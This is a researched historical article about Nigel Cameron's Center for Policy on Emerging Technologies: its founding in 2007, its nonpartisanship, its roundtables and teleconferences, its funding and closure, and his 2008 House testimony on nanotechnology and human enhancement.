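# Nigel Cameron and the Center for Policy on Emerging Technologies (C-PET)

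## What was the Center for Policy on Emerging Technologies, and why was it founded?

The Center for Policy on Emerging Technologies (C-PET) was a small nonpartisan think tank in Washington, DC. Nigel M. de S. Cameron, a British-born bioethicist, announced it in July 2007 and led it for ten years, according to Whova's *Nigel Cameron*, a speaker's biography from 2025. It aimed to encourage long-term thinking about how new technologies affect policy and society, according to Fulbright Canada's *Speaker Series* (2016). Cameron (2011) still called it a "startup think tank" in *JOIN C-PET FOR BREAKFAST IN SILICON VALLEY*, more than four years after the launch.

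Emerging technologies are early-stage technologies that people expect to have large effects on society but cannot yet describe those effects with much confidence. In 2007 the favourite example was nanotechnology, which involves making and using materials and devices at the scale of billionths of a metre. Familiar substances such as carbon and gold can have new properties at that scale, and Pew Charitable Trusts (2005) listed cancer therapies and pollution-eating compounds among the hoped-for results. Governments and companies were by then investing more than $8 billion a year in the field. Artificial intelligence was also considered an emerging technology, but it attracted far less interest from funders of policy work.

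### Cameron's route to technology policy

Cameron came to the subject through theology and medical ethics. He founded the journal *Ethics and Medicine* in Britain. His biographies date its founding to 1983, but *Ethics & Medicine* itself counts from 1984. Its first editorial, *A New Arrival* (Cameron, 1985), offered readers a forum on a "recognisably Biblical" base. In the 1990s he was a professor of theology and culture at Trinity Evangelical Divinity School, according to CBHD's *Nigel M. de S. Cameron, PhD, MBA*. He later directed the Council for Biotechnology Policy in Washington. IVP Academic's *Nigel M. de S. Cameron* names Charles Colson, the former Nixon aide turned evangelical leader, as the council's chairman.

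Nanotechnology was closer to Cameron's earlier work than it looks. Joni and Friends' *What Do We Do Now* (2025) reprints a chapter from a 2006 book he wrote with the disability advocate Joni Eareckson Tada. They grouped abortion and euthanasia as the taking of human life, and cloning and genetic engineering as the making of it. They added a further prospect, "faking life", which covered artificial intelligence and nanotechnology. They saw the same desire for power and control over human life behind all three, and complained that the pro-life movement had fixed on abortion and paid little attention to what was coming next.

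He made a secular version of the same argument at the Illinois Institute of Technology (IIT) in Chicago, where he was a research professor and associate dean at the law school. In 2005 he opened a Center on Nanotechnology and Society there with nearly $500,000 from a Congressional earmark (money Congress sets aside for a named recipient). In IIT's announcement (2005), he said that human powers over nature would grow so fast that "they could get out of control", and that a serious discussion of their use had to grow alongside them. The centre held public forums in Chicago and yearly conferences for policymakers in Washington. C-PET would hold much the same kinds of meetings, but on many more technologies and without a university's backing.

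Cameron also worked in diplomacy, serving on US delegations to the UN General Assembly and UNESCO. According to BioCentre's *Professor Nigel M. de S. Cameron*, the US government also nominated him as the UN's special rapporteur on the right to health. These facts come from biographies that his hosts and employers published, so they are good evidence of the posts he held but not of any influence he had in them.

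### The announcement of July 2007

Cameron justified the new think tank by arguing that public debate about a technology has to start early, a lesson he drew from the dispute over genetically modified food. In his account, companies developed the crops and took them to market, especially in Europe, before most people had heard much about them. By the time the public began to debate the crops, people were already anxious and suspicious, and they could reject products that were already on the market. He argued that an earlier debate might have changed the products or the rules when this was still easier to do.

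Others had drawn this lesson before 2007. At the first forum of Cameron's own nanotechnology centre, in October 2005, Brent Blackwelder of the environmental group Friends of the Earth warned that nanotechnology could go the way of genetically modified food. IIT Magazine made the same point the following year, and Rebecca Rimel, the head of Pew, had said in April 2005 that health and environmental problems needed tackling "early and collaboratively". But people who agreed on early debate wanted different things from it. Rimel presented it as a condition of nanotechnology's long-term success, while Blackwelder wanted a moratorium on the commercial manufacture of nanotechnology products until someone had evaluated their effects. An early debate that ended in a moratorium would satisfy Blackwelder but not an investor, so the food example could persuade both to take part without resolving their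 disagreement. Another difficulty is that the earlier a debate starts, the less anyone knows about its subject.

Cameron also drew an analogy with the American dispute over stem cell research. Artificial intelligence and synthetic biology (the design of new organisms) were "fast becoming science fact", he told IIT (2008), and the coming decade would bring a series of issues that could each divide the country as badly. He said democracy would struggle to cope unless the public knew more and its leaders took more interest. This concern was less about the public rejecting a good product than about every new technology becoming another culture war.

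The 2007 announcement also set out three early projects and about ten priority issues, with artificial intelligence listed first. The ordering is striking because Cameron's own centre and the best-funded new projects in the field worked on nanotechnology. But AI's place on the list doesn't show what C-PET went on to do about it.

### Was there a gap in Washington?

C-PET claimed at its launch that Washington had no standalone think tank with broad interests in science and technology policy. Congress had already lost its own Office of Technology Assessment, created in 1972. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* reports that the office produced about 750 studies and background papers before Congress stopped funding it in 1995. Some critics had found it too slow for the pace of lawmaking, and others thought it duplicated work done elsewhere. Nothing of similar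 scale had replaced it. In a trade magazine article, *The Future of US Science and Technology Policy*, Cameron (2009) called it a "disturbing anomaly" that a country which led the world in science had a policy community with so little interest in the subject.

Congress lacked an office for this work, but several organizations were already doing work close to what C-PET said no think tank was doing.

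The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, which Pew and the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars started in 2005 with $3 million for two years, is the easiest to rule out. It was part of the Wilson Center, not a standalone organization, and it dealt with the health and environmental risks of a single technology. The Potomac Institute for Policy Studies is harder to rule out. It dates from 1994, describes itself as an independent, nonpartisan institute for science and technology policy, and presents itself as heir to the Office of Technology Assessment. One could exclude it because it leans towards national security and because its office is across the river in Arlington, Virginia, but the location is a weak reason.

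Another think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), was barely a year old at the time. Nextgov's *New technology policy think tank established* (2006) reported that two former members of Congress would chair it and that it had begun in partnership with the IT Industry Council, a trade body. ITIF covered innovation, productivity and the digital economy, a fairly broad range, though narrower than C-PET's.

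The most awkward case is the International Center for Technology Assessment, a Washington nonprofit. It called itself nonpartisan and promised full assessments of the economic, ethical, social, environmental and political effects of technology, a range as broad as anything C-PET proposed. In January 2007, six months before Cameron's announcement, it co-hosted a Washington summit of public-interest groups on nanotechnology, according to George Kimbrell, one of its lawyers. It also petitioned regulators, so it was as much a campaign group as a think tank. Island Press' *Andrew Kimbrell* confirms that the lawyer Andrew Kimbrell founded it. He also sat on C-PET's steering committee.

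Taken literally, then, the claim is false, but it is true that in 2007 no well-known independent body in the city covered the whole range of new technologies, including their ethics, without campaigning or taking sides. C-PET still used the stronger wording for years. U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber BCLC to Host Focus Forums Examining Effects of Emerging Technologies* (2011) introduces it as the first "broad-based, free-standing" think tank of its kind in the capital. Cameron had made a similar claim about his Chicago centre, calling it the first at any university on nanotechnology and society. That claim was true, but only by about two weeks. IIT announced its centre on 28 September 2005, and news of $6.2 million in federal money for a much larger project, the subject of *ASU's Nanotech in Society Center hosts launch event* (2006), followed on 12 October.

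### Questions before answers

C-PET gave its fullest account of its method in August 2011, in a note attached to a press release from Constellation Research (2011), a technology research firm that had just made Cameron an adviser. C-PET said that most think tanks "focus on answers", while it would ask "tomorrow's questions", with a rule of thumb of looking ten years ahead. It would bring together people from different fields who seldom talk to one another to work out which questions about a technology would matter most. Solutions could come later, once the questions were clear and ranked by importance.

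There is a decent case for a group that works outside government with outside money, and Michael Rodemeyer, who had spent fifteen years on the staff of the House science committee, set out much of it before C-PET existed. *The Future of Technology Assessment* (Rodemeyer, Sarewitz and Wilsdon, 2005) asked what should follow the lost Congressional office. In his essay there, Rodemeyer pointed out that an adviser whom Congress pays will hesitate to raise subjects that embarrass the party in power. The National Academies, the country's most prestigious source of scientific advice, mostly answer questions from government sponsors, and often take years to do so. An outside group could raise questions that Congress had not thought of or did not want to hear. Daniel Sarewitz, one of Rodemeyer's co-authors, later joined C-PET's steering committee.

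Mixing the fields also has some merit. The panel at the 2005 forum in Chicago included an environmental lobbyist, a nanotechnology executive, an ethicist and a health lawyer. The lawyer, Joan Lebow, observed that the workers making these materials were in effect the first human subjects of the new technology, a point that a panel of chemists might well have missed.

Legislators need proposals they can enact, which questions alone do not provide. Rodemeyer himself quoted the political scientist Bruce Bimber's remark that the politician seeks knowledge "in order to do". The old Congressional office also refrained from recommending particular policies, so C-PET's restraint had a respectable precedent. But the law that created that office required it to identify alternative programmes and compare their effects, and by the early 1990s it had around 200 people to do so. Its reports gave members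 of Congress worked-out options. C-PET had no comparable staff, and by its own account it worked mainly on the stage before options are drawn up. ITIF, by contrast, says that it exists "to provide answers and point the way forward", which is closer to what a busy Congressional aide wants.

C-PET's ten-year horizon, equal to five terms in the House of Representatives, made its work even harder to sell. The Office of Technology Assessment had begun with a mandate for foresight but, according to Rodemeyer, largely gave up that work under criticism from Congress. Some members thought such studies had little practical use. Many conservatives suspected that forecasting a technology was the first step to regulating it, and argued that the forecasts would be wrong anyway. C-PET was offering Congress the kind of work it had already rejected from its own staff, and was doing so from outside with far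 less money.

The method still suits an organisation that wants to change what informed people talk about. Such an organisation depends on others to turn the talk into a bill, and C-PET did not name anyone to do this in its 2011 statement.

### How nonpartisan was it?

Because of Cameron's past, some observers doubted his neutrality before C-PET existed. When he opened the Chicago centre, the Foresight Institute's *Nanoethics heats up* (2005) predicted that anything he headed would probably be "bioconservative", meaning opposed to the more radical uses of technology on the human body. The institute, which promotes nanotechnology, added that he might surprise it.

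Somewhat surprisingly, C-PET's steering committee included Gregory Stock, an advocate of human enhancement, which means using technology to raise human abilities above the normal range. ReligionLink lists him as a former director of a programme on medicine, technology and society at the University of California, Los Angeles, and as the author of *Redesigning Humans: Our Inevitable Genetic Future*. The committee also included Kimbrell, a long-standing critic of biotechnology; Patricia Churchland, a philosopher who explains the mind through brain science; and C. Ben Mitchell, the Christian bioethicist who had succeeded Cameron as editor of *Ethics and Medicine*.

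A sceptic could still read the committee as a tactic. In the 2006 chapter, Cameron and Tada urged Christians to work with anyone who believed that biotechnology put human dignity at stake, including environmentalists and pro-choice feminists, as William Wilberforce had worked with anyone willing to oppose slavery. Kimbrell and Mitchell fit that plan. Stock does not, since he welcomed the redesign of human beings that Cameron and Tada wanted to resist, and Churchland is an equally unlikely recruit to a Christian coalition. Their presence is the best evidence that C-PET meant to host both sides of the argument. The evidence is limited, because people readily lend their names to committees and a membership list does not show who chose the topics. The members' views also ranged from enthusiasm for technology to suspicion of it, which is not the division between Democrats and Republicans.

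By 2011, according to the note in the Constellation Research release, C-PET's board of directors included the biotechnology investor Steve Burrill and Marty Apple, president of the Council of Scientific Society Presidents. It also included Mike Nelson, an internet specialist at Georgetown University who had spoken for Barack Obama's campaign on technology in 2008, and John Palafoutas, who ran the Intel-led Task Force on American Innovation. All four came from investment, technology or organised science, and none was known as a critic of technology in the way that Kimbrell was. However, a board of directors has a different job from a steering committee, and a young nonprofit has good reason to want directors who know people with money.

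The language had moved in the same direction. In 2005 Cameron had talked about human nature and powers out of control. The 2011 note opens with the complaint that the United States no longer has the most competitive or innovation-friendly economy. C-PET said there that being nonpartisan did not mean having no view, and it plainly believed that more innovation was good and that Washington was failing to provide for it. Both parties could agree with that, but it would have appealed less to Kimbrell's allies, who wanted some of these products kept off the market until regulators had tested them.

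## What did C-PET do, whom did it reach, and how did it end?

C-PET mostly organised conversations. At its roundtables, a panel of invited experts talked with an audience at the Washington office. Its teleconferences were phone calls with one or more experts that included time for questions. Cameron advertised both in emails to a Google Groups mailing list, and his emails from 2011 to 2016 are the main evidence of what C-PET did. The invitations show what he planned and whom he hoped to attract, but not who came. The only detailed account written after a C-PET event is Cameron's own, of an election forum in 2008.

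### London and the 2008 election

C-PET's earliest known event was a transatlantic dialogue planned for London in late January 2008. IIT named the sponsors as C-PET, the University of Ulster and IIT's own nanotechnology centre. Cameron, who was to moderate, ran two of the three, since he still directed the IIT centre. The guest list was impressive for a think tank only six months old. IIT expected the director of the Global Science Forum at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries; Maurizio Salvi, the European Commission's lead ethics adviser; D. K. Matai, a risk-management specialist; and Sigrid Frye-Revere, a bioethics lawyer at the libertarian Cato Institute.

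IIT promised a report on the meeting, but searches found none. The meeting was by invitation only, so a report was the only way for outsiders to learn what the participants had concluded.

The University of Maryland Biotechnology Institute and the Society for Industrial Microbiology co-sponsored the election forum, which took place on 26 September 2008, less than six weeks before the vote. According to Cameron, Michael Nelson, later a C-PET board member, gave the keynote on Barack Obama's behalf. Nelson said that Obama had 400 advisers on science and technology and would appoint a chief technology officer with responsibilities across the government. Cameron's article doesn't mention a speaker for John McCain, the Republican candidate. There may have been one, since the article covers only highlights, but a nonpartisan host would normally want readers to know that both campaigns had spoken.

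The first panel was blunt about how Washington decides which research to fund. David Goldston, who represented the journal *Nature*, thought researchers set the agenda almost entirely by themselves, while policymakers seldom discussed it thoroughly. Neil Munro of the *National Journal* called many of the capital's science debates "proxies for status and power and money". Phillip Bond, from an information technology trade association, argued that ethical and social questions should come up earlier, especially where public money was involved. Cameron had founded C-PET for a similar reason.

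Cassie Conley, whose job at NASA was to stop spacecraft from contaminating other planets or bringing anything harmful back, spoke at a panel on space. She explained that the duties in the 1967 Outer Space Treaty were getting harder to meet as private companies began to travel into space. This problem suited a ten-year horizon, since hardly anyone in Congress needed an answer to it in 2008.

The speakers on the emerging technologies panel wanted quite different policies. Jennie Hunter-Cevera, the forum's co-chair, wanted patents to last 30 years. Una Ryan, a former biotechnology executive, also opposed any weakening of intellectual property, and said the industry struggled most with late-stage trials and building factories. Caroline Wagner of George Washington University preferred to treat knowledge as a public good and favoured some barriers to the rapid introduction of innovations, because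 too much speed can cause instability. Cameron recorded these views without trying to reconcile them, so on this panel at least, C-PET hosted the kind of argument it had promised.

### From nanotechnology to the internet

In December 2009 Cameron chaired a panel on the future of the internet and community at the Dupont Summit, a one-day science policy conference in Washington. The programme, Policy Studies Organization's *The Dupont Summit* (2009), lists five speakers, two of them on privacy. Jules Polonetsky of the Future of Privacy Forum had a talk on personal data in "smart" electricity grids, and Erica Newland of the Center for Democracy and Technology had one on the Federal Trade Commission's role. Nelson was there again, to talk about how online crowds might govern themselves. The programme is useful because it comes from an outside organiser, but it shows Cameron as a guest at somebody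 else's conference.

C-PET had not yet dropped its older subjects. In January 2011 U.S. Chamber BCLC (2011), the corporate-citizenship affiliate of the US Chamber of Commerce, announced a series of forums with C-PET on nanotechnology, biotechnology and "virtual technology". The forums were to examine how these technologies might affect corporate social responsibility. The first, on ethical concerns in biotechnology and health care, was scheduled for the next day.

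By that autumn C-PET was focusing mostly on innovation and the internet. It planned seven events between 11 October and 15 November 2011, its busiest known period. Three were roundtables on innovation, which Cameron described in *INVITATION* (Cameron, 2011). The first compared national innovation policies, and its speakers included Nagy Hanna, a former head of corporate strategy at the World Bank. The last, which the research institute RTI International co-sponsored, was about technology for poor countries. One of its panelists led a project on cookstoves meant to reduce deaths and illness from smoke.

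The remaining roundtable, on 24 October, was about whether a chip could replace animals and people in drug safety tests. Cameron said this would make drugs cheaper and faster to develop but also leave regulators struggling to keep up. The only panelist he named was Ruth Lopert, a former medical adviser to Australia's drug regulator. He described representatives of the US Food and Drug Administration, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and two industry associations only as "invited". It is not known whether any of the American regulators, who would have had to act on the idea, attended.

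C-PET scheduled three teleconferences that October through what it called its Institute on the Future of the Internet. C-PET's *Global Questions on the Future of the Internet* listed Ambassador Philip Verveer of the State Department for the first, to discuss how to govern the internet after a recent international forum in Kenya. Another was to cover C-PET's "data deluge" project, which dealt with the infrastructure that genomics and other data-heavy fields would need. The third was about cybersecurity. C-PET and the team behind the Tech Policy Summit also planned a breakfast in Menlo Park, California, on 15 November to discuss the gap between Silicon Valley and Washington. Cameron described this gap as a threat to American power and global stability.

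The two election programmes offer the clearest measure of the change, because C-PET was doing the same job four years apart. In 2008, according to C-PET's *Election Roundtable Series*, its forum at the National Press Club covered space, biotechnology, nanotechnology and the federal role in research. The 2012 series consisted of six teleconferences between August and October:

| Date in 2012 | Subject | Speakers on the August schedule |
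|---|---|---|
| 23 August | Future of the internet | Michael Nelson, Bloomberg Government |
| 5 September | Citizen engagement | Marci Harris, POPVOX |
| 11 September | Science and global policy | George Atkinson, former science adviser to the Secretary of State |
| 26 September | "Government 2.0" | Alan Silberberg, Silberberg Innovations |
| 16 October | Cybersecurity | Jody Westby, Global Cyber Risk |
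| 23 October | Innovation and federal policy | Steven Burrill, Nagy Hanna and Mary Dent |

C-PET also planned to hold roundtables on energy and space, but a week before the last call it still had no dates for them. Artificial intelligence had headed C-PET's list of priorities in 2007, but it was not the announced subject of any of the events from 2011 to 2016 described here.

Cameron doesn't explain the change in his emails. It may partly reflect who was willing to speak. Nelson, an internet specialist, appears on six of these programmes between 2008 and 2014. Hanna, Westby and Daniel Caprio, a former privacy officer at the Commerce Department, appear on three each. C-PET called itself a knowledge network, but it relied heavily on a few regulars, most of whom worked on the internet, security or innovation.

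### How one teleconference worked

The innovation call of 23 October 2012 is the easiest to follow from start to finish. By August, C-PET had scheduled it with three speakers: the biotechnology investor Burrill and Hanna, both C-PET board members, and Dent, the general counsel of Silicon Valley Bank. Over the following weeks, Cameron added Julia Spicer of the Mid-Atlantic Venture Association and Philip Auerswald, an author connected with the Kauffman Foundation, which supports entrepreneurship. *join our telecon on Gov 2.0 next week* (Cameron, 2012), an email about a different call, already lists all five speakers.

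People signed up on Eventbrite. In an earlier invitation in the series, Cameron explained that C-PET would send the call-in details shortly before each event. Six days before the innovation call, he sent a last reminder, *INVITATION Innovation teleconference 10/23* (Cameron, 2012). Anyone in the world could join, but lines were limited. The call would last two hours, with Cameron as moderator and audience questions if time allowed.

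The title asked whether federal policy had a role in innovation. That was a fair question for this panel, but the choice of speakers narrowed the debate. Burrill, Dent and Spicer all came from the business of financing young companies, and nobody on the panel came from the federal government. The panel also had no obvious counterpart to Wagner, who had argued in 2008 that innovations can arrive too fast.

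Cameron told the mailing list that C-PET posted audio recordings of the series on its website shortly after each call, but searches turn up none. If it did, the recordings would have been C-PET's most useful publication, because people who missed a call could have heard it and later readers could have judged the value of what the speakers said.

### The events of 2013 to 2016

C-PET could still attract well-known speakers. In July 2013, *Join Marty Apple and Steven Chu to discuss tomorrow's energy policy* (Cameron, 2013) advertised a two-hour C-PET call on the future of energy with Steven Chu, a Nobel laureate and former Energy Secretary, and Marty Apple, the former head of a council of scientific societies.

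The following month's roundtable was about the "industrial internet", meaning networks of sensors in objects from roads to pacemakers. *Shaping the Industrial Internet, aka Internet of Things* (Cameron, 2013) includes a long passage in which the consultancy McKinsey pointed out that some of these systems already worked largely without human intervention. This is about as close as the later programme came to artificial intelligence. Cameron added that C-PET would co-host a three-day conference on the same subject that autumn, as the "knowledge partner" in an international consortium.

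A roundtable on 29 October 2014 discussed the future of cybersecurity to 2020. Its best-placed speaker was Kristin Lovejoy, who ran IBM's security services division. Jordana Siegel of the Department of Homeland Security was the only serving official among the four announced speakers, but *Next C-PET DC Roundtable* (Cameron, 2014) still listed her as unconfirmed nine days before the event.

In May 2015 C-PET returned to the government's role in innovation. *May 28 invite* (Cameron, 2015) offered free admission to anyone who registered. One of the four panelists was Stephen Ezell of ITIF, so Cameron was evidently happy to share a platform with a think tank whose work overlapped with his.

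The last known run of calls came in July 2016, before another presidential election. Norman Augustine, a former head of the defence company Lockheed Martin, was due to speak on 1 July. He had chaired the National Academies committee behind *Rising Above the Gathering Storm*, a well-known report on American competitiveness. Cameron's emails *Telecon invites* (2016) and *Two invitations* (2016) list the calls that were to follow:

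- Gary Shapiro of the Consumer Electronics Association, on 7 July
- James Greenwood of the Biotechnology Industry Organization, on 12 July
- Thomas Kalil of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, on 14 July
- Linda Moore of TechNet, a political network of technology executives, on 20 July
- Robert Madelin, an innovation adviser to the president of the European Commission, on 25 July

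Shapiro, Greenwood and Moore all spoke for industry, and Augustine had spent much of his career in it. No environmental or consumer group appears on the list. A listener would have learned much more about what technology companies wanted from the next president than about what their critics did.

### The audience

C-PET had better access to speakers than its size would suggest. Cameron welcomed Kalil "once again" and Augustine "back", so both had apparently taken part before, which is modest evidence that the earlier events took place and went reasonably well. Kalil was a serving White House official, which made his call the most direct link between C-PET's audience and policymakers. Cameron told the list that the call was closed to the press, which can make an official more candid but also leaves no newspaper report of what he said.

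Almost nothing is known about C-PET's audience. The mailing list's web archive shows one to five views for each of Cameron's messages, but this is a poor guide to readership because subscribers would have read them by email. The messages don't include attendance figures.

Searches turn up no briefing that C-PET held for members of Congress or their staff, though they were an obvious audience for a Washington think tank with so much to say about the capital's neglect of technology. Cameron billed the 2013 roundtable on the industrial internet as a "high-level briefing", but the invitation went to the ordinary mailing list. Marci Harris, who had worked in Congress and ran a website through which citizens could address it, joined the September 2012 call as a speaker.

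In 2011, Constellation Research credited Cameron with chairing a conference on technology policy at the House of Lords in London and giving a joint presentation with a member of Congress on the politics of enhanced human intelligence. It listed both among his personal engagements and did not describe either as C-PET's work.

C-PET's own publications are also hard to find. The texts Cameron gave his subscribers were by other people, as with the McKinsey passage in 2013 and a report by Madelin in 2016. A think tank that holds discussions doesn't need many publications, but without a summary or a recording, each discussion could help only the people who took part.

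### Money and closure

Little is known about C-PET's finances in its active years. It had an office at 10 G Street NE until at least the summer of 2013, and by October 2014 it had moved to the CNN building on First Street. Some invitations listed people other than Cameron as contacts for replies, so he had administrative help, but it is unclear whether he paid for it.

The available financial figures come from Intellispect and Cause IQ, two commercial websites that compile data on nonprofits. Searches found neither the Internal Revenue Service's copies of C-PET's returns nor a record in ProPublica's nonprofit database. Intellispect lists 2018 revenue of $1,195, all from contributions, and expenses of $1,245. C-PET spent $295 on accounting and $200 on legal fees, and the site's table does not break down the other $750. C-PET spent nothing on salaries, rent, travel or meetings, and ended the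 year with no assets or debts.

Intellispect calculated that C-PET's revenue had been falling by an average of 32.4 percent a year over four years, and its expenses by 40.2 percent. If the revenue figure is a compound rate, C-PET's yearly income at the start of that period, around 2014, was less than $6,000. That would hardly pay for an office in central Washington, so either somebody else was covering the cost or the decline was more uneven than the average suggests. By comparison, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which Georgetown University started in 2019, has foundations and individuals among its donors, according to its *Funding Policy*. CSET's *Annual Report 2025* reports that it quickly became the world's largest research organisation on AI policy.

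During the calls of July 2016, Cameron signed his emails both as C-PET's president and as a visiting Fulbright research chair at the University of Ottawa. He led C-PET for ten years, until about 2017, and Whova lists him as President Emeritus. Cameron's (2019) article for CARE, a British Christian charity, describes him as C-PET's former president.

His successor was James Giordano, a neuroscientist and ethicist at Georgetown University, whom the 2018 return lists as president. Most of the other members of the last board had been involved with C-PET for years. Hunter-Cevera, the secretary, and Goldston, a director, had both spoken at the 2008 forum. John Palafoutas, the treasurer, had been on the board since at least 2011, and C. Ben Mitchell had belonged to the original steering committee. Hanna, the regular speaker on innovation, was the remaining director. None of the six was paid. Hunter-Cevera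 gave C-PET two hours a week and the others one hour each, which was too little time to run a programme of events.

By then C-PET's address was in Ellicott City, Maryland, near Baltimore. Cause IQ marks the organisation as "Terminated" without giving a date. The latest return it lists is for 2018. C-PET had no money left in the bank at the end of that year, so it probably closed then or soon afterwards.

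## What did Cameron tell policymakers about nanotechnology, human enhancement and AI?

The best record of what Cameron told policymakers is his testimony to a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee on 19 June 2008, eleven months after he announced C-PET. He gave his title as C-PET's president in *Prepared Witness Testimony* but said he was speaking on his own behalf, so the views in it are not necessarily C-PET's.

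C-PET did not bring about the hearing either. The editors of the journal Democracy (2008) credited the hearing to an article they had published by Jamie Metzl of the Asia Society, who proposed international controls on genetic engineering. The printed record, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Genetics and Other Human Modification Technologies* (2008), shows that the chairman, Brad Sherman, had been waiting for someone in foreign policy to take up the subject. Sherman had also got to know Cameron over several years. He had feared that none of his colleagues would come, since voters never asked about such things at town halls. Several did come, and *Genes Without Borders* (2009), a column adapted from *CQ Weekly*, reported that members and witnesses seemed to take the subject quite seriously. The column discusses Metzl's ideas at some length but doesn't name Cameron.

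### From converging technologies to a race between states

Cameron began with "converging technologies", also called NBIC: nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science, each speeding up the others. *Converging Technologies*, a report for the European Commission (Nordmann, 2004), gave some examples: nanotechnology supplies biologists with finer probes and sensors, computers model biological processes too complex to work out by hand, and biology may in turn offer new materials for computing.

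Second, Cameron considered what people wanted these technologies for. In December 2001 the US National Science Foundation and the Department of Commerce held a workshop on convergence, which led to the 2002 report *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*. Its contributors hoped for sharper senses, better memories and direct communication between brains. In one passage they imagined humanity becoming something like a single "brain", with world peace and universal prosperity by the end of the century. Cameron thought the report was plainly influenced by transhumanism, the view that people may and should use technology to go beyond present human limits. He was most struck that senior figures at a federal science agency shared the enthusiasm. His point is fair, although a workshop report collects its contributors' hopes without committing the agency to a programme.

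He then warned that a race to enhance the brain could destabilise relations between states. It could also produce a "super-race" and so end the Renaissance and Enlightenment ideals that had sustained democracy. He gave both warnings in one sentence and did not explain how either outcome would happen.

Metzl's testimony supplies much of what is missing. He said a country that stayed out of genetic enhancement could accept falling behind, join in, or try to force the others to stop. Even a government that disliked enhancement might pursue it for fear of its rivals, unless states agreed on common rules. On democracy, Metzl asked whether people with enhanced brains might start to seem the natural choice to govern everyone else. Democracies already give equal votes to people who differ a good deal in ability, so the danger would be serious only if the gap grew much larger and the same families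 kept the advantage.

Cameron concluded that policymakers should prepare even though the forecasts might be wrong. He admitted that a super-race might seem far-fetched, but said that many capable experts did not think so. He considered it prudent to assume that leading researchers' expectations might come true.

This is reasonable when the stakes are high and the burden of preparing is small. The burden was small in Cameron's version, because he mostly asked for serious discussion. But the same reasoning would support preparing for any alarming forecast from a well-qualified person, and Congress can't prepare for them all. Another witness, the physician and biotechnology executive Paul Billings, thought large-scale attempts to redesign people would probably fail. He told Sherman that a new gun in a foreign arsenal was likely to be a bigger threat to American lives. He also pointed out that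 banning a technique can delay relief for people who are ill, so the burden is no longer small once preparation turns into restrictions.

The forecasts have been inaccurate. Cameron cited a suggestion that all cancer would be curable or manageable by 2015, and doubted only that patients in poor countries would benefit. Cancer still killed millions of people that year, in rich countries as well as poor ones. The 2002 report predicted that fast links between brains and machines would transform factory work and control cars. More than twenty years later, factories do not run on such links. Neuralink, the best-known company in the field, first put its implant into a person in January 2024, a paralysed man who used it to control a computer. Cameron had allowed for error, so these failures don't refute him, but they weaken his case for planning around what leading researchers expect.

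### Six sets of questions, or five

Cameron said that nanotechnology raised six sets of questions for ethics and policy, but he numbered only five. The sixth is probably human augmentation, his other term for enhancement, which he covered next under its own heading.

The first set was about hazards. Cameron drew on a 2004 report by the insurer Swiss Re to argue that critics might be overstating the risks to health and the environment, but that a serious misjudgment could do enormous damage. The second was about privacy and the social order. He mentioned radio-frequency identification chips, retinal scanning and face identification, and said that electronic databases had already made medical records much harder to keep confidential. This part of the list has aged best, since people now unlock their phones with their faces. It also has little to do with nanotechnology itself, so the list is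 a better guide to converging technologies in general.

Cameron's third concern was equity. He expected nanotechnology's benefits to go mainly to those who were already wealthy, creating a "nano-divide", though some people hoped it would be cheap enough to reach everyone.

The fourth set, on military uses, is a single line with no explanation, which is surprising at a hearing about a possible arms race. Sherman went into more detail, saying that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was spending millions on a programme to improve soldiers' performance in combat and wanted soldiers who could eat and sleep less without lasting harm. Near the end of the hearing, he asked "all three panelists" about this research. The record contains no remark by Cameron after the midday break, so he had apparently left.

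Cameron considered the fifth set, on the human condition, the most important. He said new technology challenged people's assumptions about what a human being is and what is "proper to ourselves". He did not tell the subcommittee where his own assumptions came from. A later article for a Christian readership, *In Search of “Better Humans” and a Brave New World* (Cameron and James, 2021), started openly from the Judeo-Christian tradition.

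In Congress, he appealed to human rights instead. Donald Manzullo, a Republican member, asked the witnesses whether there was any fixed standard for judging truth. Cameron replied that people with very different beliefs could accept human rights for their own reasons. This was a sensible answer for a mixed audience, but people can agree that everyone has rights and still disagree about whether enhancing memory would violate any of them.

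### Restoring a function or adding one

Cameron's main ethical distinction was between therapy and enhancement. He counted restoring human functions as therapy, and adding functions that humans do not have or raising existing ones, especially intelligence, "to a level not found in humans" as enhancement. He admitted that the line was hard to draw in practice but said the principle was clear.

Cameron's distinction applies to the use of a device and cannot sort the devices themselves. A cochlear implant, which turns sound into electrical signals for the hearing nerve, gives a deaf person some access to a sense that most people have. Someone born deaf has no earlier hearing to restore, so "restoration" has to mean bringing a person closer to what humans can normally do. But if engineers adapted the implant to pick up sounds that no human can hear, it would add a new function. In a passage that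 Nordmann quotes, contributors to the 2002 report similarly called cochlear and retinal implants promising steps towards new sensory organs, and imagined a sense that would let a person "gulp" down a whole book. Cameron recognised the difficulty that one device could serve both purposes, and called such technologies "dual use" because they would start out as legitimate treatment.

A memory drug is harder to classify. It restores a function in a patient with dementia, but would clearly fall into Cameron's other category if it gave a healthy person a better memory than anyone has ever had. Most demand would probably come from people between these two cases, such as a student with an ordinary memory who wants a very good one. That use fits neither category, because it restores nothing and some people already have very good memories.

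Sherman proposed a stricter rule at the hearing, that nothing should raise a person above the human average. This would rule out the student's drug, but it would allow a healthy person with a slightly weak memory to take it to reach the average. Metzl doubted that anyone could draw a firm line between removing harmful genes and choosing desirable ones, because everyone carries many mutations and screening for some means selecting others.

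Edward Royce, the senior Republican, asked Cameron about inherited diseases such as sickle cell anaemia. Richard Hayes of the Center for Genetics and Society had suggested that couples could avoid passing on these diseases by screening embryos. Cameron answered that screening was controversial, both among opponents of abortion and among people who considered it eugenic. He expected this controversy to create pressure for changes to the genes that people pass on to their children, since such changes could prevent the disease without discarding the embryo. Moral objections to screening could therefore help to bring in a technique that many people feared more, and because it would be a treatment, it would fall on the approved side of Cameron's line.

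### The transhumanist reply and the European alternative

Transhumanists reject the idea that human nature sets a limit. James Hughes, who ran the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, argued in *Beyond Human Nature* (2007) that the concept is an illusion which people invoke selectively, and that it places no ethical constraint on enhancement. His argument appeared in a book that Cameron co-edited, so Cameron was willing to publish his opponents. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* describes the transhumanist alternative, which is to welcome the technology, defend human rights and individual choice, and act against specific threats such as the military or terrorist abuse of biological weapons.

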